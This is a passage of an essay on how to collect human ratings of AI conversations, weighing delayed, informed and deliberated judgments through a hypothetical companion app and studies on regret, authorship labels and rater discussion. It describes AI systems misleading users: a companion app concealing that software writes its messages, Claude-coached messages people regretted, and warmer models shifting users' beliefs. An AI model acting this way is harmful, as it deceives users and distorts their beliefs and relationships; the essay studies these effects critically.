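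Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time. Their trust ratings changed in 40 cases, falling in 32, and their relevance ratings changed in 54, falling in 36. In interviews, participants attributed the changes to trying a suggestion, looking something up or rethinking their original question. One had confidently repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues before one of them pointed out that the policy no longer existed. Another raised a rating after reading several papers on the subject. Gebreegziabher and colleagues conclude that checking and context changed people's minds more than the passage of time did.

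This is a nice result from a very small study. The second rating came only 44 hours after the first on average, and over two thirds of the conversations concerned homework. Of the five qualities rated, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and five independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance more than a fifth of the time. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether the later ratings were more accurate or reflected raised expectations or hindsight. The repeated questioning may have had its own effect, since one participant said it had made her warier of flattering feedback.

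Observing whether people follow advice is a poor substitute for asking them to rate it a second time, because people evidently act on advice that does them no measurable good. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave 2,302 British adults a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76 per cent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, including 62 per cent of those with the most severe problems. Yet the people who had discussed a problem were no better off than the control group, 60 per cent of whom also said they had followed some advice.

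Waiting can also correct immediate ratings that are too harsh on a conversation worth having. In this trial, discussing a personal problem lowered people's well-being for a while compared with chatting about hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. A developer who trained a model on how people felt right afterwards would have taught it to avoid personal problems.

### Regret needs something to go wrong

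Sharma and colleagues looked for regret in ordinary use by running automated classifiers on 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 to flag any that might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of distorting someone's picture of reality, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. The above-average thumbs-up rates described earlier came from a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations.

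In a small number of cases, the harm seemed to have already happened. One cluster of about 50 cases involved people who had sent messages that Claude had written or coached, often to a partner or someone they were dating. Many regretted it, sometimes at once, and said things like "it wasn't me". Another cluster of about the same size involved people who had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies or hidden surveillance. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most still held these beliefs. Users also gave fewer thumbs-up than average to conversations in which they had acted against their values, and more than average to those in which they had adopted false beliefs.

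These cases do not show how often people regret sending an AI-written message. The classifiers found the harmful cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, so people who sent a message and were privately pleased with it or ashamed of it would not appear among them. Sharma and colleagues could also see regret only if people expressed it in the same conversation. They would miss someone who realised three months later that Claude had talked them out of a good marriage, or that nobody had been following them. The cases are therefore at best indirect evidence of what people think after weeks or months.

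The contrast is still useful because it has a plausible explanation. If a message reads like somebody else's work, the recipient may say so or stop answering, and the sender finds out quickly. Someone who believes the neighbours are spying on them can interpret a wave as pretence and the lack of one as a sign that they are hiding something. Six more months of this adds apparent evidence for the belief and no correction, so a delayed rating would probably be as favourable as the first.

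Friendship with a chatbot falls somewhere between the two. Occasionally an event exposes the difference, as when Mara breaks her ankle and needs someone to bring her groceries. But she could go years without such an event, so a rating she gives after weeks or months may come too early to reflect it.

### Why a later yes can mislead

People may keep a mistaken first judgment, but they can also abandon a correct one, and then the delayed rating is worse than the quick one it replaces.

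In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster describes adaptive preferences, which people unknowingly adjust to fit what they can get. His title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If the company asks Mara in the spring how Jonah compares with the friends she has lost touch with, she may sincerely say that the phone calls were always a bit of a chore. But she has had no new calls to judge by, and since the autumn the calls have stopped being available. Delay works against the developer here, because the longer the app displaces her friends, the more reason she has to decide that she never needed them.

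Elizabeth Harman's objection is harder to answer, because it applies even when someone's later attitude is entirely reasonable. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), she examines the inference from "if I do this, I'll be glad I did" to "I should do it". One case, which goes back to Derek Parfit, concerns a fourteen-year-old girl deciding whether to have a baby now or wait until she is older. If she has one now, she will love that child and be glad she did not wait, since waiting would have meant a different child. Her gladness will be reasonable and involve no mistake about the facts. But it will come from an attachment that the decision itself created, so it doesn't show that having a baby at that age was a good idea.

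Something similar can happen on a smaller scale with a companion app. After a year, Mara has private jokes with Jonah and a record of every bad day he talked her through. She wouldn't trade these for a year of evenings at a climbing club with people she never met and so doesn't miss. A developer who concludes from her answer that the app was the better choice is making the inference that Harman rejects. If she had joined the club, she would by now have private jokes with its members and be glad of those.

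A delayed rating also depends on memory, and people forget some things more readily than others. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues asked volunteers to hold a hand in painfully cold water. In one trial they kept it in water at 14 °C for a minute. In the other they did the same, then kept the hand in for another half a minute while the water warmed by a degree, which was still painful but less so. When the volunteers had to choose one trial to repeat, about two thirds chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. They seem to have judged each trial largely by its worst moment and its end, and given little weight to how long it lasted.

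Minutes of cold water are very different from months of companionship, and the volunteers made their choice within minutes. If the same thing happens with Jonah, though, it would hide the harm that matters in the second version of the app. Each evening was pleasant enough, but the harm came from how many there were, which this kind of memory tends to leave out. A company could also raise its ratings without improving anything else by asking for them right after an affectionate goodbye.

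A record can help people judge an experience after a delay. BITE showed people the original exchange before asking them to rate it again, and an app could show Mara how many hours she had spent with Jonah. She might misjudge the hours without a record. Two weeks after the deactivation trial ended, people who had given up AI for a fortnight reported using it much less than the comparison group did, but the usage records that some participants shared with Zhao and colleagues showed no significant difference. Fewer people shared records than answered the questions, so the records may have missed a real effect, but it would be rash to rely on the self-reports alone.

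### Telling learning from getting used to it

One could reply that some changes of mind are learning. Mara may have thought in the first week that only lonely people talk to chatbots, and then found that Jonah helped her work out what to say to her mother. Perhaps her friends really were poor listeners, in which case the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues measured could partly reflect an accurate discovery. If a developer dismissed every later yes as adaptation but accepted every later no as insight, the developer would learn nothing from the delay, having already decided what the right answer was.

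One way to tell the two apart is to ask people what they found out and then check it. The BITE participant who lost trust in ChatGPT could name the policy and the colleague who corrected the error. If Mara says that Jonah has made her better at difficult conversations, her mother might be able to say whether she has improved. Claims about knowledge are easier to check, because students who revise their opinion of what they have learned can take a test. But a developer can't check a statement like "I just feel differently about friendship now", even though it may be true.

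Elster's other test is whether a preference lasts when the available options change. A preference learned from experience usually does, while an adaptive preference tends to reverse once the missing option returns. Suppose a neighbour starts inviting Mara to dinner on Thursdays. If her low opinion of human company disappears within a month, it was probably sour grapes. If she goes every week, enjoys herself, and still says that an evening with Jonah is as good, her endorsement deserves more weight. The test is not conclusive. A strong habit can also survive the return of alternatives, and people who have come to want something more while liking it less might not switch even when switching would make them happier.

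Random assignment can show whether an opinion depends on something that should be irrelevant. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people assigned relationship-seeking models were more inclined than the others after a month to believe that AI systems really are conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. A single conversation had no such effect. The truth about AI consciousness was the same for everyone in the trial, whichever model they used. The relationship-seeking models talked about their feelings because the researchers had added a list of numbers to their internal activity, which is no evidence that AI systems in general have feelings. So the change in belief looks much more like influence than learning.

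In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. Some of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile of the user, and some had neither. As the days passed, people felt closer to all three kinds and found them more useful. They had no more regret about what they had shared or decided with the personalised versions than with the plain one. They also became more willing to say that seeking friendship from a chatbot is acceptable, whether or not the chatbot was personalised.

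That is a noticeable shift for less than a week, but everybody in the trial talked to an AI, so we can't tell how much of it came from the conversations and how much from answering the same questions twice. A randomised trial with a comparison group could show that the conversations changed people's standards of friendship, but it would leave open the main question of whether the new standards are worse. As Mill argued, people who have tried something often know more about it than people who haven't, and five days of decent advice might be a good reason to think better of chatbots.

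None of these tests would detect Harman's kind of case. Mara could have a good memory, plenty of invitations and no false beliefs, and still be glad of the past year for reasons that exist only because she spent it with Jonah. The mother in Harman's example can be glad that she had her son at fourteen and still tell her own daughter to wait. So it may help for the company to ask Mara whether she would recommend a year like hers to somebody who has just moved to the city, knows nobody, and has not yet met Jonah. Her answer would then draw on what she has learned without depending on her attachment to him. It would still reflect any change in her standards, because she would advise the newcomer using her current idea of what a friend is.

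## Does giving raters the relevant facts expose a counterfeit?

In the first version of Mara's app, one honest sentence from the company would correct the lie about who writes Jonah's messages. Psychologists have estimated how such a sentence affects people's ratings by showing them the same words and changing only the stated author.

### Same words, different author

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine such studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience and received a sympathetic reply. A language model wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions, than participants who knew that an AI had written theirs.

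Psychologists often express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group. In the first study, the human label raised empathy ratings by a d of 0.34. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated that study with 272 people and a newer model, and found a d of 0.47. If labels had no effect, a random person who believed the author was human would give a higher rating than a random person who didn't about half of the time. With a d of 0.34, that rises to about 60 per cent. So knowing the truth lowers people's approval but doesn't eliminate it. *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier report on the same research, notes that people rated all the replies positively, whatever the label.

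The pattern for closeness is similar. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students in Germany spent 15 minutes exchanging answers to questions with an unseen partner. Either real students or PaLM 2, a Google language model writing as invented students, had written the partner's answers in advance. Participants then rated their closeness to the partner from 1 to 9. When the questions were personal and all participants believed the partner was human, they felt closer to the invented students (4.48) than to the real ones (3.85), apparently because the invented students revealed more about themselves.

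Telling people that the partner was an AI lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The label accounted for only about 1.5 per cent of the variation that other factors left unexplained (a partial eta squared of 0.015). Closeness still grew by about a point during the conversation, compared with 1.2 points when people believed the partner was human.

Kleinert and colleagues also found that people wrote replies about 8 per cent shorter when they thought they were talking to an AI, and that people who wrote less felt less close. The partner's answers were the same under both labels, so the difference in length came from the participants. If the company tells Mara on the first day that Jonah is an AI, she may put less into her evenings with him and then report, accurately, that she got less out of them. If it tells her in the spring, she will be judging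 evenings on which she believed he was a man. A developer who wants to build an openly artificial companion needs the judgment that follows a first-day briefing, because its users will never believe they are talking to a human.

### When the truth comes out afterwards

In *Revealing the source*, Jain, Pareek and Carlbring (2024) asked 140 people to rate answers to ten personal problems for authenticity, professionalism and practicality. ChatGPT had written half the answers, but the raters thought human counsellors had written all of them, and they rated ChatGPT's higher on all three measures. Six months later, 111 of them rated the same answers again with the sources shown. Ratings of the human answers rose by between 0.42 and 0.57 standard deviations, while ratings of ChatGPT's hardly changed. The human answers were now rated higher for authenticity (d = 0.45), and there was no significant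 difference in professionalism or practicality.

After raters learned the sources, their ratings of the human answers rose more than their ratings of ChatGPT's fell. A reward model trained on choices between pairs would learn much the same thing whichever ratings moved more, because it uses only the gap between the two scores. But Jain and colleagues could not separate the effect of learning the sources from the effect of the six months between ratings, because no group rated the answers a second time without learning the sources. They also could not match each person's two sets of ratings, so some of the shift may come from who dropped out.

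Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain later ran a version with an extra step, in *Perceived Authorship and Conversational Evaluations*. As Dolan (2026) describes in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, 84 graduate students of clinical psychology rated three transcripts of human therapy and three generated by a customised version of ChatGPT. With no labels, the students preferred the ChatGPT transcripts. When the researchers swapped the labels, the students again preferred the ChatGPT transcripts, which they now believed were human. When the researchers revealed the true sources, the students rated the human transcripts higher on empathy, professionalism and factual correctness. The result for factual correctness is suspicious, since nobody had changed any facts in the transcripts.

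### The rater follows the label

Researchers have to vary the author and the label separately to find out whether a true label has a different effect from a false one. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, did so with replies to medical questions from an online forum. Each of 1,454 people read one reply, written by a physician or ChatGPT and given a true or false label, and rated it from 1 to 5.

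| Rating and actual author | Told "chatbot" | Told "physician" | Gain from the physician label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, chatbot's reply | 3.58 | 3.94 | 0.36 |
| Trust, physician's reply | 2.76 | 3.12 | 0.36 |
| Empathy, chatbot's reply | 3.30 | 3.65 | 0.35 |
| Empathy, physician's reply | 2.33 | 2.58 | 0.25 |

In Ruben and colleagues' medical study, labeling a reply as a chatbot's lowered trust in it by 0.36 points, whether a chatbot or a physician had written it. The label's effect on empathy ratings differed slightly between the two kinds of reply, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kleinert and colleagues likewise found no sign that the label mattered more when it was true. One weakness of the medical study is that Ruben and colleagues excluded everyone who misremembered the label, and the groups told "physician" ended up twice as large as those told "chatbot", so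 the people remaining in each may differ.

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed clinicians guessed who had written unlabeled psychological advice at about chance level, but they rated advice higher when they believed an expert had written it.

Informed ratings are still worth having. A shopkeeper who learns that a banknote is forged is right to refuse it, even though the note itself hasn't changed. But she would also refuse a genuine note if the police wrongly told her it was forged. We can learn from her refusal how she regards forgeries, but we have to rely on the police to know whether this note is one. In the same way, a briefing can expose the lie about Jonah only because somebody at the company already knows it is a lie and is willing to say so. Mara's revised rating then shows how much the fact matters to her. This makes informed judgment only as reliable as whoever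 writes the briefing, which is a particular worry if the writer is the AI system being rated.

Even correct labels have not produced consistent results. In the medical study, the chatbot's replies beat the physicians' on empathy when both were correctly labelled (3.30 against 2.58). The physicians' replies seemed hurried to independent coders, though, so outscoring them was not hard. Pareek and Jain's students preferred the human therapists once they knew the truth. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a third experiment, in which people given correctly labelled replies felt equally heard by humans and by AI because the AI's better wording offset the effect of its label. An informed rating combines the quality of the words with the importance of the source, so a developer who looks only at the total can't tell an excellent imitation from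 a mediocre original.

### Insight or prejudice?

People might rate a machine's sympathy lower once they know its source because they realise something is missing. When a friend writes to Mara at midnight, the friend loses some sleep, and the message is valuable partly because the friend thought Mara was worth it. Jonah gives up nothing to send his midnight message. But people might also rate the sympathy lower because they dislike machines, as an employer might mark down a good application on seeing a foreign name. If the lower ratings reflect insight, developers should train on informed ratings. If they reflect prejudice, training on them would teach a model that good help is bad whenever the model honestly says where the help came from.

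There is some evidence that raters' judgments reflect insight. Rubin and colleagues had an AI model write replies that emphasised understanding a person's feelings, sharing them, or caring about the person. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, labelling a reply as human or AI made almost no difference to ratings of the replies that showed understanding, but people rated the sharing and caring replies as more empathic when they believed a human had written them. Simple dislike of machines should have lowered the ratings of all three. Some participants also chose to wait for a human to read about their experience instead of getting an immediate reply from an AI, and a few would have waited up to two years. They can't have been hoping for better wording, because the human would not reply.

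Other results look more like prejudice, or at least like a general tendency to rate AI lower. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice with an AI label as less empathic (d = 0.27), but also as less reliable (d = 0.28). A label crediting a human and an AI together lowered ratings as much as one crediting the AI alone. If people had only missed a human who cared, a human's involvement should have restored some of the rating. Ratings of how easy the advice was to understand did not change, so people were not rating everything lower. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, participants rated a discussion partner as less neutral when it was labelled an AI than when it was labelled a human (d = 0.52), even though a partner can be neutral without caring about them.

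A lower reliability rating isn't necessarily prejudice, though. A patient who can't check the advice may reasonably judge it by who wrote it, just as she would trust a pharmacist over a plumber on drug doses.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying how much the author cared as well as whether the author was human. Everyone would get the same comforting reply to a problem of their own. Some would be told that a volunteer stayed up to write it, some that a bored employee pasted it from a list in five seconds, and some that an AI generated it. Suppose the average ratings are 8, 6.5 and 6 out of 10. Then 1.5 points of the 2-point penalty for AI also apply to a human who made no effort, and only the other 0.5 is specific to AI. If the employee's reply also scored 8, the whole penalty would be specific to AI. The researchers should also put the same labels on something where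 care is irrelevant and anyone can check the answer, such as a worked sum, so that any penalty for AI would measure plain dislike.

The result could still be ambiguous. People may resent the bored employee, who could have cared and didn't, but not an AI. And even if a lack of care explained the whole drop, a critic could still say that people are wrong to want care.

### People who choose the AI

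Mara chose to download her companion rather than being assigned one at random. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that choice matters. In two experiments, participants first said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes, told them truthfully which it was, and asked about the conversation.

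People rated the AI as more empathic than a human only if they had asked for the AI. Those who had wanted a human but got an AI rated it no more empathic than other people rated human listeners, although they were somewhat more satisfied. Better replies don't explain the difference, because a language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathic in both groups. Two raters can therefore know the same facts, read equally empathic replies and still disagree because they wanted different things beforehand. An AI company that briefs and surveys only its own customers will mostly hear from people who wanted an AI.

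This may also explain a puzzle in Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. They let people choose between a human's reply and an AI's, both truthfully labelled. People usually chose the human, but they rated the AI's replies higher when they chose the AI. People rated the AI's replies only after choosing the AI, so the ratings don't show what those who chose the human would have thought of the same replies. A developer also has to decide whether to treat the choice or the rating as the informed verdict, because the choices favour the human and the ratings favour the AI.

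Shi and colleagues then asked participants whom they would choose next time. Of those who had just talked to an AI, 70.1 per cent chose an AI, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. The experience changed people's preferences whichever partner they had originally wanted. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for 28 days. The share who would discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share who would do so with a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent (people could pick both). Willingness to use an AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among participants assigned personal topics but fell by 1.2 points among those assigned impersonal ones, so using ChatGPT for a month was not enough by itself to raise it.

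All these people knew they were talking to software. Some of the change was probably learning, since participants found the AI more supportive than they had expected, and those who had asked for a human found the stranger less supportive than they had expected. But knowing the truth did not stop their preferences from shifting, and it would not keep Mara's standards from changing in the fourth version of the app.

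### Finding out after a lifetime

Philosophers have a more extreme case of discovering the truth late. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, and asked whether they would plug in for life. Most people say no. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers found that 84 per cent of his participants refused. Many philosophers have taken this as evidence that we want to have friends and do things, not just to feel as if we do.

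Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine a stranger coming to the door and telling them that their whole life has been a simulation. Somebody plugged them in by mistake, and they may now leave or stay. When the story gave no details of the real life outside, 46 per cent chose to stay, though nearly all should have left if people simply wanted reality. When they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 50 per cent stayed, and when they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent stayed.

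De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the life one has because one already has it. People who think they live in reality don't want to enter the machine, and many who imagine having always lived in the machine don't want to leave it. Both groups know the relevant fact, that the machine's experiences are not real, but they start in different places. De Brigard asked his students to imagine learning the truth when they already had a great deal to lose, as Mara did in the spring.

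These were small groups of students imagining a situation that nobody has been in, and there are other good reasons to stay. Someone who leaves the simulation loses everyone they love, even if those people are programs. Those who stayed would also have their memory of the conversation erased, so they would never have to live with what they had learned. The equivalent for Mara would be an offer to keep Jonah and forget that he is software, which is much easier to accept than talking to him tomorrow knowing what he is.

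Weijers tried to remove the preference for the status quo. In one of his scenarios, a stranger has unknowingly spent half her life in the machine and half in reality, had most of her best experiences in the machine, and must now pick one for good. About 55 per cent of participants thought that the machine would be best for her. The stranger nearly qualifies as Mill's judge because she has lived both ways, but the participants made the judgment. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven's *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study* (2018) compared the machine with a pill that has a similar effect. Only 29 per cent of participants would plug into the machine, but 53 per cent would take the pill. Some of the resistance to Nozick's machine therefore seems to be a dislike of tanks and wires, just as some of the penalty for AI sympathy may be a dislike of AI.

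A company can't avoid this problem by giving more facts, but it can measure it. It could tell consenting test users an unwelcome fact about a companion, with some randomly assigned to learn it before the first conversation and others after a month. If most of the early group leaves and most of the late group stays, habit or attachment explains part of the late group's approval. The company would still have to decide which group's judgment to trust.

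### Can a friend be software?

Many users of companion chatbots already know the relevant facts. Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, Marita Skjuve and Asbjørn Følstad interviewed 19 users of the companion app Replika for *My AI Friend* (2022). The users knew that they were talking to a chatbot but still called it a friend, and described a friendship that revolved around their own needs more than one with a human would. Ignorance of what Replika is can't explain why they call it a friend, so either they or the people who call such friendships counterfeit are wrong about what friendship requires.

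John Danaher sides with the users in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). He starts from Aristotle's distinction between friendships based on usefulness or pleasure and the best kind, in which two people admire each other's character and wish each other well for their own sake. Hardly anyone denies that a machine can be useful or pleasant company, but Danaher argues that it could also be a friend in the best sense. This is supposed to require shared values and mutual goodwill, honesty about who one is, rough equality, and a life shared across many activities. He thinks equality and shared activities are engineering problems, and that human friends often fall short on them too. Goodwill and honesty seem harder because they depend on inner states, but Mara can't observe those in her human friends either. She believes that they care about her because of how they act over the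 years, and if a machine acted the same way just as consistently, she would have the same grounds for believing that it cares about her.

This argument's weak point is the step from the same behaviour to the same grounds. Behaviour is good evidence of concern when concern is the best explanation of it. When Mara's friend drives across the city at midnight, it is hard to see why she would unless she cared. Jonah is warm because a company trained him to be, perhaps on ratings from people who enjoyed warmth. Once we know of another explanation like this, the warmth is weaker evidence of concern. Kirk and colleagues turned up their model's warmth, and nobody would say that this increased its concern for its users. The same applies to people, such as the salesman's colleague, who behaved perfectly for as long as she wanted his client list.

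Danaher could answer that people's warmth also has a history, in upbringing and evolution, and that we don't call a kind person's kindness fake because her parents rewarded it. That is fair, so training alone doesn't settle the matter. But she still has something to give up. She can be tired or busy, or have a better offer, and come anyway. Jonah has no evening of his own to sacrifice, and he couldn't end the friendship if he wanted to. In *Friendship, Robots, and Social Media* (2017), Alexis Elder borrows another idea from Aristotle, who compared false friends to false coins. Elder worries that sociable robots could pass for real friends in the same way.

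Some psychologists think it is unhelpful to ask whether empathy is real. On the view Wenger and colleagues describe, it matters more whether the person receiving it feels cared for and comforted. A reply that comforts Mara would then be good enough, and counterfeit empathy would be barely possible. But the salesman's lunches would have been acceptable by the same reasoning.

Danaher also claims, more modestly, that machines can add to a life that has human friends in it even if they never become the best kind of friend. This claim is easier to accept, and a rating form with separate boxes for "good company" and "cares about me" would allow for it.

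### What no briefing can settle

We can safely tell Mara in a briefing that a language model writes Jonah's messages, that the company can change or withdraw him, that he does nothing for her between conversations, and that she has spent 312 hours with him, because somebody can check all of these claims. It is harder to say whether Jonah cares about her, which is what she would most like to know.

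Whether "Jonah does not care about you" is true depends on what caring means. If caring requires feelings, the answer depends on whether a language model can have any, and there is no agreed test for that. Anthropic says in Claude's constitution that it is uncertain about Claude's moral status. If caring means reliably acting for someone's good, Jonah might care about Mara, depending on how well he does it. Even with a complete account of the software, Mara would still have to decide which meaning she intends, and philosophers who know the same facts disagree about this. Full-information theories of well-being assume a judge who has all the facts, but a company has to write its briefing before anyone has agreed on what they are.

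Leaving the sentence out isn't neutral either, because Mara will then rely on what she already believes. The app may have shaped those beliefs, as the warmer models did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. A company can't solve this by writing that experts disagree, because a reader may think that means the chances are even, which few of the experts would say.

A company can at least test how much users' verdicts depend on the dispute over whether Jonah has feelings. It could give similar users different defensible briefings, one stressing that there is no good evidence that he has feelings and another stressing how little anyone knows about consciousness, and compare their verdicts. Or it could ask Mara whether she would call this a friendship worth having if Jonah feels nothing, and then whether she would if he does feel something. If she says yes to both, her approval doesn't depend on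 the answer, and the company can record it without taking a side. If she says yes only on condition that he feels something, recording a plain "yes" in the training data would imply that he does, which neither she nor the company knows.

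## Does thinking and discussing before rating improve the verdict?

In the third version of her app, Mara has the facts but has never considered that Jonah needs nothing from her. There are three ways a company could get her to deliberate before she answers, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

The app could give her more time alone by showing her the question and making her wait until the next morning to answer. It could ask for her reasons before she gives her rating, either by having her write down why she would or wouldn't call Jonah a friend or by having her answer an interviewer's questions. Or it could have her talk to other raters. She and Tom, who uses the same kind of companion, would first answer separately. If they disagreed, they would explain their answers to each other in a chat and then answer again in private.

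Researchers have mostly tested discussion on people who label text online for small payments. Many of those tasks have an answer key, so researchers can check whether answers improved after discussion.

### Arguing about questions that have answers

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked raters whether a sentence showed that a named person had lived in a named place. This is harder than it sounds because the official rules are odd. Holding national office counts as having lived in the country, but working in a city does not count as having lived there. Each rater gave an answer, wrote a justification, read an earlier rater's argument for the opposite answer, and then decided whether to switch.

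Raters who only answered were right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for raters who also justified their answers and then read a counter-argument. More than half of the gain came before the counter-argument, since the first answers of raters who had to justify them were already right 66 per cent of the time. Having to give reasons may have made them more careful, but Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that the extra work had deterred weaker raters.

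Having raters argue has an advantage over simply hiring more of them. Most raters made the same mistakes on these sentences, so the accuracy of a majority vote levelled off at about 58 per cent however many people voted. A statistical method that gives more weight to reliable raters reached 64 per cent. When Drapeau and colleagues combined that method with argument, and kept only raters who wrote fairly complex justifications, accuracy reached 84 per cent. However, the right answer to all 20 test sentences was yes, so anything that made raters more likely to say yes would have looked like an improvement.

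In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) replaced MicroTalk's stored counter-argument with a live chat between two raters who disagreed. Accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for MicroTalk on the same questions. In a chat, a rater can respond to the other person's actual mistake rather than one somebody might make.

The second task in *Cicero* was a word game with many possible answers. In one practice question, raters looked for a word related to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". "Business" goes with "suit" but also with "corporation", and "knot" goes with "tie" but is also a unit of speed, which leaves "card". Twelve raters went from 66.7 per cent right to 98.8 per cent after discussing their answers in pairs. There were only seven questions and no comparison group, and raters earned a bonus for holding the right answer at the end of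 a discussion. Still, it makes sense that discussion would work so well here, because once one rater points out that a knot is a unit of speed, the other can see that it's true.

These gains could have come from the second look rather than the discussion. To check this, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, gave two groups of raters a second look at the same kind of sentence without any discussion. One of the groups also learned that others disagreed. Neither group's answers detectably improved. Only raters who discussed the sentence in small groups did better. The two groups without discussion had about 25 people each, so a small benefit could have gone undetected, but the result gives a company little reason to treat Mara's answer as deliberate just because she has seen the question twice.

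### Arguing about questions that don't

When Drapeau and colleagues tried an early prototype, almost as many raters gave up a right answer because of a bad argument as gave up a wrong answer because of a good one. They dealt with this by selecting better raters. But they could detect the problem, and confirm that the selection had helped, only because they knew the correct answers.

The researchers also compared arguments by ordinary raters with arguments they had written themselves. The raters' arguments changed people's minds 20 per cent of the time and the researchers' arguments 46 per cent of the time, but the share of changes that went to the right answer showed no clear difference. Skilled writing changed more minds without making the changes more reliable. Suppose a good writer persuades Mara that her relationship with Jonah was a friendship, or that it wasn't. That question has no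 answer key, so the company will see that she changed her mind but won't know whether her new answer is more accurate.

Schaekermann and colleagues also had groups discuss whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic. Sarcasm has no official definition, so the researchers could count how often the groups ended up agreeing but could not report whether discussion had made the labels more accurate. Groups were less likely to agree if members attributed their disagreement to a vague definition or to personal taste, and people would give both reasons for disagreeing about "friend".

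If a group does agree about something like friendship, the agreement is hard to interpret. Schaekermann's groups agreed more often when one member did most of the writing. On the sentences with an answer key, those agreements were also more likely to be right, perhaps because that member knew the rule. In a discussion of friendship, the member who talks most may not know more than the others. Groups that started two against one were no more likely to settle on the majority's answer than not to, which is some evidence against groupthink.

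In the tasks where discussion measurably improved accuracy, raters also had a shared standard to argue from. In *Cicero*, Chen and colleagues gave each rule about living in a place a short name that raters could cite, and raters used those names in 70 per cent of discussions. Mara and Tom have no rule to cite unless the company supplies its own definition of friendship, and their labels could then no longer test that definition.

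Raters may not need to agree. If each can be right about their own life, as the constitutive reading allows, a procedure that rewards consensus would erase a real difference between them. Schaekermann's raters could mark a case "irresolvable", an option worth copying. The researchers also ended up paying a bonus to every group that reached a shared label, which is less worth copying.

Some of the benefit should carry over, though, because people who disagree about contested goods usually disagree partly about facts. Tom might say that his companion once asked how his job interview had gone, and Mara might reply that it has never asked him for anything. He can check his messages to see whether she is right. The discussion will have given him a more accurate picture of what he is rating, which is the standard Sobel's argument supports, even if he and Mara still disagree about how much that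 fact matters.

### The posters people regretted

The best-known evidence against giving reasons comes from Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*. They asked 43 women at the University of Virginia to evaluate five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat perched on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their degree and career plans. All of them then rated the posters and were unexpectedly allowed to choose one to take home, while nobody was watching.

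Of the 21 students who had written about their degrees, 20 took a poster of a painting, compared with only 14 of the 22 who had analysed their reasons. About three and a half weeks later, a researcher phoned the students to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. Those who had analysed their reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied.

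Wilson and colleagues think people wrote down the reasons that were easiest to put into words. It is easier to say what is funny about a poster of a cat on a rope than what is good about a Monet. The students came up with about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and then rated the posters in line with those reasons. Over the next few weeks the reasons faded and their usual taste came back, but they already owned the humorous posters they had chosen.

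This is worrying for Mara because Jonah, like the cat, has good points that are easy to list. He answers within seconds, remembers everything and never gets annoyed. Her oldest friend's merits are harder to list. When Montaigne tried to explain in the sixteenth century why he had loved his friend La Boétie, he could say only "because it was he, because it was I". Asking people to justify their ratings could therefore favour a counterfeit built from features that are easy to name.

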